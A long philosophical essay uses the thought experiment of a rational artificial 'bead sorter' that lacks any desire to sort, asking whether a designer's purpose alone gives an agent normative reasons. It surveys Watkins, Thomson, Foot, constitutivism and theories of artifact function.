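# Agents built for a purpose without any desire to pursue it: whether a designer's intentions alone give an artificial agent reasons

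## What the objection claims and the distinctions it depends on

Purpose-based accounts of reasons hold that what a thing is for can, by itself, settle some of what it has reason to do. On such an account, if somebody makes a rational creature to do a certain job, the creature has a reason to do it simply because the job is its purpose. Philosophers do defend similar claims, some of which extend well beyond rational creatures. Watkins (2025), for example, argues in *Reasons for Non-Agents* that there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when smoke reaches them. The bead sorter is an imaginary creature used in an objection to purpose-based accounts. The objection is short, and most of the difficulty is in describing the example correctly.

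An engineer builds an artificial agent, the sorter, to sort glass beads by colour. It can tell crimson from scarlet and pick up a bead two millimetres across. It also understands language, makes plans, weighs considerations and changes its mind when it finds a mistake. It knows who built it and what for. It has interests of its own, such as watching the weather, but it has no desire to sort beads, and sorting them would not help it get anything else it wants. Nothing of value depends on the job either. Nobody uses the beads or likes looking at them, and whether they are sorted makes no difference to the engineer, who has gone on to other work. Given a tray of mixed beads, the sorter asks why it should sort them.

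Many people are inclined to say that there is no good answer. "Because the engineer built you to" is true, but the sorter knows that already, and it seems entitled to shrug. The objection turns this reaction into an argument:

1. If having a purpose is enough for there to be a normative reason to do what serves it, then there is a normative reason for the bead sorter to sort beads.
2. There is no normative reason for the bead sorter to sort beads.
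3. So having a purpose is not enough for there to be a normative reason to do what serves it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the purpose-based account has to reject a premise. Premise 1 assumes that sorting beads really is the sorter's purpose, although it looks like a purely logical claim. If sorting beads is not its purpose, the account implies nothing about the case. Premise 2 is the one that relies on intuition, and it is a strong claim because it denies that the sorter has even a weak or outweighed reason.

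### What one example can refute

The objection is to the claim that whenever an act serves an agent's purpose, there is a reason for the agent to do it. A single agent that has a purpose but no reason to do what serves it would make this claim false, even if the agent is odd and the claim holds in many ordinary cases.

The example is still compatible with the claims that purposes often come with reasons and that a purpose gives a reason when the task is worth doing. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling discusses cases in which two factors together are enough to settle that someone ought to act, but neither is enough alone. Keeling is writing about what people ought to do overall, but a similar pattern could hold for purposes and single reasons. A purpose might contribute nothing in the sorter's case but help to give an agent a reason when another factor is present.

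The example can seem to show more than this because of the method behind it. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor, a procedure that Keeling traces to Shelly Kagan. Generalising from one such pair requires the doubtful assumption that the factor makes the same contribution whatever else is present. Keeling cites John Horty's example of someone deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain each count against running, but together they may count against it less, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Moving from "the purpose adds nothing for the sorter" to "purposes never add anything" therefore requires a theory of how reasons combine. The numbered argument does not depend on that generalisation, so it does not require such a theory.

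### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which an agent acts. An explanatory reason is whatever explains why an agent did something, even if the agent never considered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, since she is faithful and infidelity would hardly favour murder anyway. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she is unfaithful.

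A normative reason for the sorter would be a fact that favours its putting the red beads together, and the dispute is about whether there is any such fact. The sorter has no motivating reason to sort, because it does not sort. If it grouped a few blue beads to see how they looked together, its curiosity would indicate a motivating reason for doing so. The engineer's plan is an explanatory reason for the sorter's fine fingers and good eye for colour.

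"Because the engineer built you to" can therefore mislead as a reply to the sorter's question. It is a good explanation of why the sorter exists and how it came by its equipment. Anyone who offers it as a normative reason also claims that the same fact counts in favour of sorting. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) makes a related distinction for machines. How people programmed a robot, together with its surroundings, explains what the robot does, but whether the robot acts in the light of anything it takes to favour the act is a separate question.

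No definition of "normative reason" will settle the matter. Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, held that "counts in favour of" just means "is a reason for", and that nobody can explain the concept in other terms. Other philosophers try to explain it in terms of what agents ought to do, good deliberation, or ends of some kind. But those are substantive theories rather than definitions, and the sorter is one of the cases they must be tested against.

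### Having a reason, what one ought to do, and irrationality

The sorter could have a reason to sort even if it does not have to sort. Premise 2 is therefore easy to accept on bad grounds, since the lack of a requirement does not show the lack of a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. If the embarrassment matters more, then all things considered one ought to keep quiet, but the joke's being funny is still a reason to tell it. A reason that carries some weight but can be outweighed by others is called a pro tanto reason. Suppose that a storm is coming and the sorter has waited all month to watch one. Perhaps it ought to go to the window, but that would not settle whether it also had some reason to stay with the beads.

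Irrationality is different again, since according to Broome's *Reasons and rationality*, how rational people are depends only on the state of their minds, whereas their reasons often depend on the world outside. Broome's *Practical reason* gives the example of a person who intends to drink a glass of liquid and is equally rational whether it holds gin or petrol, so long as nothing in the person's mind registers the difference. Parfit gives two cases in which what is rational differs from what you have reason to do. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, although you have no reason to. If you do not know that a dangerous treatment would save your life, it would be irrational to take it, although that is what you have most reason to do.

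A sorter that ignores the beads need not be irrational. It intends no end to which sorting is a means, and it does not believe that it ought to sort. If it did believe this but did not intend to sort, it would violate what Broome calls enkrasia, the requirement to intend to do whatever you believe you ought to do. Even then, the belief might be false. A defender of the purpose-based account can therefore agree that the sorter is rational to leave the beads alone, so the objection also depends on the claim that nothing counts in favour of sorting them.

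The phrase "has a reason" also has a looser and a stricter sense. Logins (2022), in *Stage Setting*, points out that "she has a reason to leave" can be true of someone in a burning building who doesn't know about the fire. In the stricter sense, people have a reason only when they are in a position to use it in deliberation. In the example, the sorter knows what the engineer built it for, which removes most of the difference between the two senses. If the sorter still seems to have no reason, that isn't because it doesn't know its purpose.

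Someone can know a fact without seeing what it supports. Logins describes Ben, a game show contestant who has picked one of three doors in the hope of winning a car. The host, who is not allowed to open Ben's door or the door with the car, opens another and reveals a goat. Given what Ben now knows, the remaining door is twice as likely as his own to hide the car (two chances in three against one), but Ben, like many real contestants, cannot see this. Logins holds that, relative to Ben's evidence, there is a reason for him to switch, but that he is in no position to use it. Likewise, the sorter's failure to find an answer to its own question is some evidence that there is no answer, but not proof.

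### Why the example leaves so much out

Suppose the engineer had built a creature to sort pills, and patients would fall ill if it stopped. Everyone would agree that the creature had a reason to sort, but the patients' health would be enough to give it that reason, so we couldn't tell whether its purpose mattered too. To test whether a purpose gives an agent reasons, we need an example in which nothing else could.

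The task is morally neutral so that value can't give the sorter a reason to do it. On value-based theories, as Parfit describes them, facts about what is good or worth achieving provide our reasons. Such theories supply no reason to do a morally neutral task, because doing it and leaving it undone are equally permissible and neither option benefits or harms anyone, including the sorter. The engineer is the most likely source of a value-based reason. If a sorted tray would delight the engineer, the sorter may have an ordinary reason to do someone a small kindness, so the example specifies an engineer who neither gains nor loses.

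The missing desire clears away the reasons that desire-based theories recognise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ronnie wants to dance, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for him to go. Parfit distinguishes two forms of such theories, and the example has to block both. On one, you have a reason to do whatever might help to fulfil a desire you have now. On the other, you have a reason to do whatever you would be motivated to do if you knew the relevant facts and thought them through. So it is not enough that the sorter feels no pull towards the beads this morning. "Desire" has to cover any state that disposes it towards an end, including its aims, concerns and commitments. Sorting must serve none of these, and further information and reflection must not produce a new one that it would serve. (Whether a missing desire is enough on its own to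 rule out a reason is what divides internalists from externalists about reasons.)

The stipulations rule out value and desire as sources of reasons, so any remaining reason to sort must come from the purpose, provided the case contains no other source. They don't show that no reason remains. Inferring that from the absence of value and desire would assume that purposes supply no reasons, which is the point in dispute. Premise 2 therefore needs other support, and the objection as it stands relies on a reaction that most people are expected to share, that nothing left in the case favours sorting.

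### Additions that spoil the case

The example isolates the designer's intentions only if the sorter has no other source of reasons to sort. Suppose the sorter would enjoy sorting if it tried, but doesn't know this and so has no desire to try. On nearly any theory, it now has a reason to sort. A desire-based theorist can say that it would be motivated if it knew. Parfit believed that desires never provide reasons, but he allowed that pleasure does, as does the distress or distraction that an unfulfilled desire can bring. The example therefore also fails if the sorter feels restless when it sees mixed beads.

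It is more tempting to add that the sorter fears being switched off, since we naturally imagine that an engineer would scrap a sorter that does not sort. If the fear is well founded, the sorter has a reason to sort because it wants to go on existing and sorting keeps it in existence. That reason has nothing special to do with its purpose. If the fear is groundless, the case resembles the hotel that is not on fire. Sorting may be rational for the sorter, and the imagined danger may be its motivating reason, but a nonexistent threat gives it no normative reason. Readers who picture a frightened creature will find it hard to distinguish these judgments, so it is better to leave the fear out.

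A sorter that is grateful to its engineer has a concern for the engineer, which is already a desire in the broad sense. Whatever it feels, it may also owe the engineer something for its existence. The example therefore has to exclude the feeling, and either exclude the debt or at least make clear that sorting beads would not repay it. Making the engineer indifferent to the beads also helps show that sorting them would not be repayment.

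An order or a request complicates the case in a different way, because people can apparently create reasons by speaking. Enoch (2011), in *Giving Practical Reasons*, starts with an example in which you have no reason to read a mediocre draft on a topic that does not much interest you until its author asks you to look at it. A review on the law site Jotwell reports that the likely examples Enoch examined seemed only to trigger conditional reasons that people already had, such as a reason to help a friend with a small task if the friend asks. Whether a request creates a reason or triggers an existing one, an engineer who says "sort these, please" has added something to the case besides a purpose.

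Building a creature for a task does not amount to asking it to do the task. On Enoch's analysis, as the review describes it, someone who gives a reason by asking intends to create a reason for another person, who recognises that intention and responds to it. The engineer who shaped the sorter's fingers need not have intended this. A defender of the purpose-based account could still use the idea of a trigger, and say that every agent has a standing reason to do what its maker made it for, and that the engineer triggered this reason by making the sorter. But the claim that every agent has such a reason restates the purpose-based account, and it needs support from outside the example.

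## Which accounts of reasons the objection is aimed at

Purpose-based accounts differ in how much they claim. The strongest version, which the bead sorter threatens most directly, fits into a single schema:

> If x has purpose P, then any fact that helps explain why x's doing A would serve P is a reason for x to do A.

Here x can be anything that has a purpose, whether or not it can think. The schema doesn't require x to want anything, and it doesn't require anything good to come of A.

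A smoke detector's purpose is to warn people of fire. Smoke is a sign of fire, which helps explain why sounding would serve that purpose, so by the schema the smoke is a reason for the detector to sound. Steam from a shower may also set it off, but sounding at steam warns nobody of a fire, so the steam explains the noise without counting in favour of it. The schema can therefore separate normative from explanatory reasons even where there is no mind. The same holds for a Venus flytrap, a plant whose hinged leaves snap shut on insects that touch the hairs inside. If the leaves are for catching prey, a fly's being inside is a reason for the plant to close them, but a child's poking the hairs with a pencil is not.

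Suppose a crimson bead is lying among the sorter's blue ones. That fact helps explain why moving the bead would serve the purpose of sorting by colour, so by the schema it is a reason for the sorter to move it. This answer differs slightly from "Because the engineer built you to", since the engineer's intention gives the sorter its purpose, and the purpose makes an ordinary fact about a bead into a reason. A defender could tell the sorter "because that one is crimson" without mentioning the engineer, much as you might tell a cook to lower the heat because the milk is about to boil over. But this probably doesn't help. The cook cares about the milk, whereas the sorter can ask why the colour should matter to it, and the only reply refers to the engineer again.

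The schema is appealing partly because purposes seem to end a series of "why?" questions. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, gives the example of building a ladder. It should have sides to hold the rungs, and rungs so that people can climb it. Anyone who then asks why a ladder should help people climb hasn't understood what a ladder is. The sorter's question resembles that last one, except that the sorter already knows what it is for.

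Other theories of reasons have a similar form. Finlay's (2020) *A “Good” Explanation of Five Puzzles about Reasons* defends the view that a reason for an agent to do something is an explanation of why it would be good, in some way and to some degree, for the agent to do it. The purpose-based schema replaces "would be good" with "would serve its purpose" and drops the restriction to agents. The two views agree about the sorter only if serving a purpose is a way for an act to be good. The fact that sorting is good for getting beads sorted doesn't establish this, because tipping the tray down a drain is good for getting rid of beads in the same sense, and nobody thinks the sorter has a reason to do that. A purpose-based account has to single out sorting from everything else the sorter could bring about, and it uses the sorter's purpose to do so.

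### Watkins's argument about smoke detectors and flytraps

Many philosophers would object to the schema even before considering the sorter, because it gives reasons to smoke detectors. On what Watkins calls the standard picture in the doctoral thesis *Within ‘Reason’* (2023), normative reasons can only be reasons for agents to do things. Joseph Raz is an example. According to Vaesen's *How Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* (2006), Raz held that norms apply only to human agents and their actions, so people may have reasons but objects do not. Watkins describes non-agents as things that cannot do even rudimentary practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do).

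The argument against the standard picture goes like this:

1. On the standard picture, there are no normative reasons for anything that cannot reason about what to do.
2. Smoke detectors and Venus flytraps cannot reason about what to do.
3. But there are normative reasons for a smoke detector to sound when smoke reaches it, and for a flytrap to close around its prey when something stimulates it.
4. So the standard picture is false.
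5. Theories that analyse reasons in terms of the standards of good practical reasoning leave no room for the reasons in step 3.
6. So those theories are in serious trouble.

Most people will want to resist step 3. A sceptic may suspect that "reason" has shifted to its explanatory sense, since there is a reason why detectors sound in smoke. This is hard to maintain when a detector has a dead battery and stays silent in smoke. There is no sounding to explain, but people naturally say that it should be sounding.

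A sceptic may also suspect that the reasons really belong to people. A household has reasons to want its detector to sound, and perhaps we loosely describe these as reasons for the detector. That is fairly plausible for a detector but much less so for a flytrap in a bog that nobody has ever visited, since whatever favours its closing can't come from an owner's wishes. It therefore helps the argument to have a plant in it as well as a device. (The word "should" might still express only a standard of good functioning in both cases, which is a harder worry to answer.)

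Step 5 concerns a family of theories called the reasoning view. In the general form Logins gives in *The Reasoning View*, a consideration is a normative reason for someone to do something if and only if it is a premise in some possible good reasoning of theirs towards doing it. If you could reason well from the dark clouds outside to taking an umbrella, the clouds are a reason for you to take one. The view's attractions, according to Logins, include its simplicity and its straightforward account of how normative reasons are linked to motivating ones. The clouds that favour taking the umbrella can also be what motivates you to take it.

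A smoke detector does no reasoning, good or bad, towards sounding its alarm, so the smoke can't be a premise in that reasoning. It is simpler for a defender of the reasoning view to deny step 3 than to emphasise the word "possible" and ask what the detector would conclude if it had a mind. A detector with a mind would be a very different thing, and the same method would presumably give stones reasons too.

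The sorter poses no such problem for the reasoning view, because it can reason. On this view, the sorter has a reason to sort if the following is good reasoning: "I was built to sort beads, and these beads are mixed, so I'll sort them." If it is bad reasoning, it gives the sorter no reason. The general form of the view doesn't settle whether the reasoning is good, so someone who holds the view can accept or reject a purpose-based account for creatures that reason without giving up any part of the definition.

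### From smoke detectors to the sorter

Watkins's examples cannot reason, and the sorter can, so the sorter may not bear on the argument. Whether it does depends on what makes step 3 true. The schema would explain both examples, because detectors and flytraps have purposes. But their benefits could also explain them, since a detector's sounding can save lives and a trap's closing feeds the plant. One could hold that these benefits provide the reasons, and so accept Watkins's whole argument while denying that the sorter has any reason to sort beads that are of no use to anyone.

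One way to choose between these explanations is to consider a case where sounding the alarm benefits no one. Suppose smoke reaches a working detector in a derelict house, miles from anyone, with nothing in it worth saving. If there is still a reason for the detector to sound, saving lives was not the only source of such reasons, and the detector is much like the sorter with its useless beads. If there is no longer a reason, the detector's purpose was never enough to provide one. People who were confident that there was a reason for a detector above a child's bed to sound may well be less confident here, which is some evidence that the child was affecting their judgment.

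Suppose, though, that someone insists that there is a reason for the derelict detector to sound. They should then say the same about a mindless machine that sorts useless beads. Now let the engineer improve this machine in stages until it can plan, deliberate and take an interest in things other than sorting. Assume that the improvements don't change what it is for, since that would spoil the comparison. It would be odd if the machine lost a reason by becoming able to recognise reasons. Someone who denies that the improved machine has a reason to sort seems to have two options. They can say that there was never a reason for the mindless machine to sort, which undermines the claim about the detector. Or they can say that becoming an agent changes what can count as a reason, perhaps because only something that an agent could care about can favour its acts.

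The second option conflicts with the conclusion in Watkins's thesis that we must not analyse what it is to be a reason by appealing to capacities that only agents have. A restriction that applies only to agents might avoid this conflict, but it would need an explanation. So if purposes alone explain the reasons in step 3, then Watkins has some grounds for saying that the sorter has a reason too, and the objection directly challenges the thesis. Watkins also treats individual reasons as less basic than the amount of reason there is for something to be done. In those terms, the objection is that the amount of reason for the sorter to sort is zero.

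Few people will want to accept that a smoke detector has reasons. Even Ruhr-University Bochum's announcement *Eliot Watkins joined our research group* lists the claim among Watkins's "more unusual positions". A purpose-based theorist can avoid the claim by restricting the schema to agents, but the objection still applies because the sorter is an agent. The restriction also weakens the case for the account, since its defender can no longer cite detectors and flytraps as clear cases in which a purpose gives a reason.

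### Thomson on toasters and people

In *Normativity* (2008), Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that some kinds of thing set a standard for their members. What it is to be a toaster settles what makes a toaster good, but pebbles have no such standard. If a thing can be a defective member of its kind, Thomson held, there are things it ought to do. A toaster ought to toast bread, because a toaster that doesn't is defective.

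Thomson gave the same sort of account for people, based on the kind "human being". Roughly, people ought to do something if they would be defective as human beings otherwise, and a reason for doing it is a consideration that supports the conclusion that they ought to. To give a similar account for the sorter, we first have to specify what kind of thing it is.

If the relevant kind is "bead sorter", the same reasoning applies as in the toaster's case. A bead sorter that can sort but never does is a poor one, like a sheepdog with no interest in sheep, and facts that support this verdict would be reasons for it to sort. But the sorter is also a rational creature, and it may be a perfectly good one even if it never sorts. Thomson recognised that things belong to several kinds at once and, roughly, let the wider kind take priority. By that rule, a poisoner who never poisons anyone may be a defective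 poisoner, but it doesn't follow that they ought to poison someone, because a human being can refrain from poisoning people without being defective.

If the sorter is judged as a rational creature, the rule means that it ought to sort only if a rational creature that ignores its purpose is to that extent defective. Facts about toasters don't show this, so anyone who claims it would have to explain what is wrong with the sorter as a rational creature when it reasons well, understands its situation and harms nobody. Thomson's view therefore implies that the sorter has a reason to sort if "bead sorter" is the kind that counts, but probably not if "rational creature" is.

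### Foot on natural goodness

Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) also ties evaluation to kinds, but the kinds are species of living things. The standard for an individual comes from the way its species lives, grows and reproduces. Oaks need deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats its share but takes no part in the hunt is defective too. Foot argued that human vices are defects in the same sense, and that people can have reasons to do things like keep a promise whether or not they want to. Foot therefore agrees with the purpose-based account that some reasons don't depend on a desire.

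Foot's view nevertheless doesn't apply to the sorter, because the sorter belongs to no species. Foot also distinguished natural goodness from the goodness that things have only in relation to the needs or interests of others, and a designer's intentions could give the sorter only the second kind. If sorters reproduced, and lived by sorting beads as bees live by gathering nectar, a sorter that wouldn't sort might be defective in Foot's sense. But sorting would then keep the sorter alive, so it would no longer be a task that benefits nobody.

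John McDowell raised a related worry about this kind of naturalism in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995). He imagines a wolf that acquires reason, can consider alternatives to what comes naturally, and wonders whether to idle through the hunt and still take a share of the prey. Telling it that wolves need to hunt together doesn't settle the question, because it can accept this and still ask why it should do its part. The sorter can likewise accept that it has a purpose and ask why it should pursue it, though less is at stake. If the wolf idles, the rest of the pack goes hungrier, so a defender of Foot can appeal to something besides the nature of wolves. In the sorter's case there is only the purpose to appeal to, and it comes from a designer rather than a form of life. The sorter is therefore a more serious test than the wolf for the view that being designed for a task is enough to give an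 agent reasons, but a less serious one for Foot's view.

### Velleman and Katsafanas on aims built into agency

In *New Shmagency Worries*, Leffler (2019) describes constitutivism as the view that constitutive features of agency, actions or attitudes explain normative phenomena such as reasons, values or moral norms. A constitutive feature is one that a thing must have to be the kind of thing it is. David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas both hold that action has a constitutive aim and that this aim is a source of reasons. Constitutivism can therefore look like another purpose-based account, on which agents get reasons from what agency is for, much as the sorter is supposed to get them from what it is for.

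The comparison fails because, as Singh explains in *What's in an Aim?*, Velleman and Katsafanas both use "aim" to mean a goal that the agent actually pursues. Katsafanas uses the example of chess. People who push pieces around a board without trying to checkmate anyone aren't playing chess, and "trying" here refers to a motivational state of the player. For Velleman, behaviour counts as action only if it is somehow regulated by the goal of integrated knowledge of what one is doing. For Katsafanas, action aims at pursuing ends and overcoming resistance along the way. Singh points out that saying action itself aims at something can be misleading, because only agents have motivational states.

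A constitutive aim is a desire in the broad sense of "desire". If Velleman or Katsafanas is right, the sorter has the constitutive aims, because it acts whenever it goes to the window to watch the weather. The engineer's intention that it sort beads doesn't give it a further aim of sorting them, so on these accounts it would have a reason to sort only if sorting served an aim it already had.

The example already excludes reasons that come from constitutive aims, but these aims are easy to overlook. On Velleman's view, the sorter would have trouble making sense of its own behaviour if it began picking out crimson beads while knowing that it didn't care about them. If it could make sense of this by thinking that it is a bead sorter and that bead sorters do this, it would have a reason to sort, but the reason would come from its aim of understanding itself. On Katsafanas's view, a difficult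 sorting job might appeal to an agent that aims at overcoming resistance. We should therefore suppose that the job is too easy to offer any resistance, which is plausible given the sorter's good eyes and fine fingers. Christine Korsgaard's version of constitutivism bases norms on a thing's internal organisation rather than on a designer's intentions, so it does not obviously help the engineer either. As Silverstein describes it, the function of action is to constitute the agent, and an agent can presumably do that without sorting beads.

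So the bead sorter is not a counterexample to these views, though they have other problems that are instructive for the purpose-based account. Singh distinguishes authoritative norms, such as moral ones, from merely formal norms, such as the rules of chess, which look like requirements but don't by their nature have authority over anyone. According to Singh, an aim shared by all agents would explain why a standard of success applies to every agent, but not why it has authority for any of them. On Singh's reading, Katsafanas deals with this gap by starting from the already normative principle that if you have an end, you should strive to fulfil it.

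A purpose-based account needs a principle about purposes, much as other accounts need one about ends. But Singh notes that philosophers vigorously dispute whether even structural norms like the one about ends have authority, and the principle about purposes seems harder to defend. An end already moves the agent who has it, so a reason can appeal to something in the agent. The engineer gave the sorter a purpose but no such motive. Singh's own proposal, which replaces goals with commitments, would help only if the sorter had committed itself to sorting, which the example also rules out.

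The accounts compare as follows.

| Account | What fixes the purpose or aim | Is that enough for a reason? | Does the bead sorter's case apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full schema | Design, a history of selection or a thing's own organisation | Yes, for anything that has a purpose | Yes, if sorting is the sorter's purpose |
| The schema restricted to agents | The same | Yes, but only for agents | Yes, on the same condition |
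| Watkins on non-agents | Design for the detector and natural selection for the flytrap, on the usual view of functions | Only if purposes alone explain the reasons in these cases | Only on that assumption |
| Thomson | The kind to which a thing belongs | Yes, if a member of the relevant kind would be defective for not acting | Yes if the kind is "bead sorter", probably not if it is "rational creature" |
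| Foot | The form of life of a species | Yes for human beings, whatever they happen to want | No, because the sorter belongs to no species |
| Velleman | The agent's own goal of understanding what it is doing | Yes, for acts that serve the goal | No, because sorting does not serve this goal |
| Katsafanas | The agent's own goal of pursuing ends and overcoming resistance | Yes, for acts that serve the goal | No, provided that sorting is too easy to offer resistance |

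## Whether the creature really has the purpose its designer intended

A defender of the purpose-based account can reject the assumption in Premise 1 of the objection that sorting is the bead sorter's purpose. Perhaps the engineer tried to make a bead sorter but instead made a rational creature with sharp eyes and an interest in the weather. The defender can then agree that the creature has no reason to sort.

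Whether this reply works depends on what gives a thing one purpose rather than another. Philosophers have appealed to its maker's intentions, its history and how it works now.

### Intention, history and present organisation

On an intention theory, a thing is for a task if somebody designs, makes or uses it intending it to perform that task. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga lists John Searle and Lynne Rudder Baker among the defenders of this kind of view. The theory easily explains the functions of new inventions. Gideon Sundback's first zip was for joining two edges of cloth, even though no earlier zip had done this, and Artiga thinks a prototype that did not yet work would also have had that function. The theory has more trouble with unintended functions. For example, a totem pole may strengthen a group's sense of identity even though nobody put it up for that purpose.

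Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, objects that it would take something like magic to put a maker's goals inside an inanimate object. But an intention theorist doesn't have to claim that the goals are in the object. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, points out that debts are real even though nothing could be in debt in a world without minds. Whether a knife is for cutting might likewise depend on what somebody once intended, even though the knife contains no intention.

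Selection theories instead explain function by history. Ruth Millikan and others hold that a biological trait is for whatever effect led to its selection, which is why hearts are for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise. Eaton defends a similar account of artefacts, on which people go on copying an object because earlier ones did something well. Teflon came out of a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, but people noticed what it was good at and made more of it for that purpose. The first item of a new kind poses a difficulty for this account because it has no such history. Artiga's own theory combines history with intention. On this theory, an artefact clearly has a function when people have reproduced things of its type partly because they performed that function, and somebody also designs, makes or intends to use this one to perform it.

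On other theories, a thing's function depends only on how it works now. For Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Tugby, in *Teleology*, argues for a related view on which the part must contribute to one of the system's goals. Artiga objects that on Cummins's view a part that contributes nothing has no function, and so can't malfunction either. Timothy Schroeder's "Functions from Regulation" (2004) suggests a way to avoid this problem. Roughly, a thing's function is what something else regulates it to do, and regulating it involves correcting it when it strays. A heater that responds badly to its thermostat still has a function, because the thermostat goes on correcting it. In the sorter's case, the regulator would be something that steers its hands back to the beads. Nothing in the example does this, and if something inside the sorter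 did, it might well count as a desire in the broad sense.

### Four ways for the desire to be missing

The example doesn't yet explain why the sorter has no desire to sort. The theories give different results for different explanations, so it helps to separate four versions:

- **Forgotten.** The engineer meant to install a desire to sort, but forgot.
- **Withheld.** The engineer knowingly left the desire out.
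- **Lost.** The sorter wanted to sort and did so for years, and then the desire went.
- **Bypassed.** The sorter never needed the desire, because a separate mechanism moves its arms and sorts the beads while it thinks about the weather.

The table shows whether sorting is the sorter's purpose in each version.

| Version | Maker's intention | Selection or reproduction | Present organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
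| Forgotten | Yes | No if it is the first of its kind; yes if people copied earlier sorters because they sorted | Probably not |
| Withheld | Yes, if the engineer still meant it to sort | The same, unless leaving out the desire makes it a new kind of thing | Probably not |
| Lost | Yes | Yes if it comes from a copied line; perhaps also if people kept it running because it sorted | It once had the purpose but has probably lost it |
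| Bypassed | Yes for the whole machine; for the mind only if the engineer gave it a part in the sorting | As for the forgotten desire, but for the machine or its arm mechanism | Yes for the whole machine, no for the mind |

The forgotten, withheld and lost versions could be physically identical today, in which case someone who looks only at their present organisation must say the same about all three. Eaton thinks that physical examination can never settle what an artefact is for, because that depends on a wider context. In Eaton's example, a Martian archaeologist digs up two indistinguishable objects at sites far apart and could not discover what either was for, even with the best microscope.

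The withheld version also depends on what the engineer intended. The engineer may have wanted to find out what a rational creature does when it knows its purpose and has no wish to fulfil it. In that case the sorter is the subject of an experiment, and it serves its purpose by ignoring the beads. The objection works only if the engineer left out the desire but still meant the thing to sort, for example because the engineer expected the sorter to see the point of sorting for itself.

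The bypassed version faces a dilemma, although it looks like the cleanest way to have the purpose without the desire. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, gives an account of agents, including robots, on which the parts get their functions from the ends of the whole. When a part has the function of moving the agent towards those ends, the movements it causes are the agent's own. If the arm mechanism is such a part, it disposes the sorter towards sorting, which makes it a desire in the broad sense, so the sorter has the desire after all. If the mechanism instead works the arms much as a stomach digests food, without involving the agent, then the mechanism is for sorting, but the rational creature has little part in the sorting. It is hard to see why a purpose of the arms should then give the creature a reason.

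An objector can strengthen the case by giving the sorter predecessors. In this version, people once had a use for sorted beads, and for fifty years engineers copied whichever sorters sorted them best. Nobody needs sorted beads any more, but the workshop makes one last sorter to the old plan and accidentally leaves out the desire to sort. This sorter meets both of Artiga's conditions, because its maker meant it to sort and its predecessors exist because they sorted. Yet it seems no more obliged to treat that history as a reason to sort than the original sorter was to treat its engineer's intentions as one. A defender who says that this sorter never had the purpose of sorting has to rely on its present organisation.

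(The engineer's loss of interest could also cause trouble. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, explains an artefact's function by the part it plays in some agent's pursuit of a goal, and nobody is now pursuing any goal that involves the beads. One might conclude that the sorter's purpose lapsed when the engineer moved on. But a tin opener in an abandoned house still seems to be for opening tins. Anyone who disagrees can imagine an engineer who still intends the sorter to sort and would be neither better nor worse off if it did.)

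### Whether the missing desire is a defect

A thing can be for a task that it never performs. Silverstein mentions a very poor knife, one made of cotton. On an intention theory, the knife is still for cutting if its maker meant it to cut, which is why failing to cut is a fault in the knife but not in a cotton handkerchief.

This presumably has a limit. de Ridder (2006) holds that nobody can reasonably ascribe a function to an artefact while knowing that its physical make-up is utterly wrong for it, as a pencil's is for working as a laptop. The cotton knife may be near that limit, but the sorter isn't, because it could easily sort the whole tray if it wanted to.

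Baker defines malfunction more narrowly than failure. An artefact malfunctions when it fails to perform its intended function even though that function is physically possible and a competent operator is trying to use it for that function in the conditions it was designed for. So an amulet that doesn't ward off harm isn't malfunctioning, because its intended function is physically impossible. A car that won't start because it has no petrol isn't malfunctioning either, and neither is a computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old.

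By this definition, the sorter isn't malfunctioning when it leaves the beads alone, because nobody is trying to use it, and if we think of it as its own operator, it isn't trying either. It can still have the function of sorting, just as a car without petrol is still for driving. If somebody set out a tray and told it to start, we would have to decide whether its desire was more like petrol or a brake cable. A car is designed to have petrol added later, but the brake cable should be there when it leaves the factory. A desire the engineer forgot to include is like a missing cable, but one the engineer withheld may be more like petrol, if the engineer expected somebody to come along and talk the sorter into the job.

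Hughes (2009), in *An artifact is to use*, defines malfunction as being incapable of performing as well as normal examples of the same type. If a sorter is the only one of its type, there are no normal examples to compare it with. The last sorter from the old workshop gets less done than its predecessors did, but it is unclear whether it can't match them or merely won't. That question never arises for a toaster, and Hughes's definition, though it suits toasters, gives no way to answer it.

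The lost desire raises a similar problem. Baker counts damage among the sources of malfunction, and a corroded wire that removed the desire would be damage. But suppose the sorter lost the desire because it thought about the beads for a year and concluded that they weren't worth its time. It would have stopped sorting even though its reasoning worked as well as ever. That is a defect if we judge it as a bead sorter, but it may not be one if we judge it as a reasoner.

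So we can't tell from the missing desire alone whether the engineer made a faulty bead sorter or no bead sorter at all, because judging the desire requires already having a view about what the sorter is for. In McAdam's account of human agents, the faculty of desire is supposed to track the agent's good and get the agent to pursue it. Someone who already believes that the sorter's overall end is sorting can call its faculty of desire faulty, because it never sends the sorter to the beads. Without that belief, one can say that the faculty is working normally and that the sorter's real ends are the ones it pursues at the window.

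### Korsgaard on internal organisation

Korsgaard holds that a thing's function lies in its internal organisation, which gives the defender a principled way to say that the engineer did not make a bead sorter. As Silverstein describes her view, a house is something organised so that it can serve as a habitable shelter, and a structure that can't do this isn't a house, whatever its builder intended. Aristotle, whom Korsgaard follows here, accepted that a blind eye is an eye in name only, and by the same reasoning an axe that cannot chop is not an axe.

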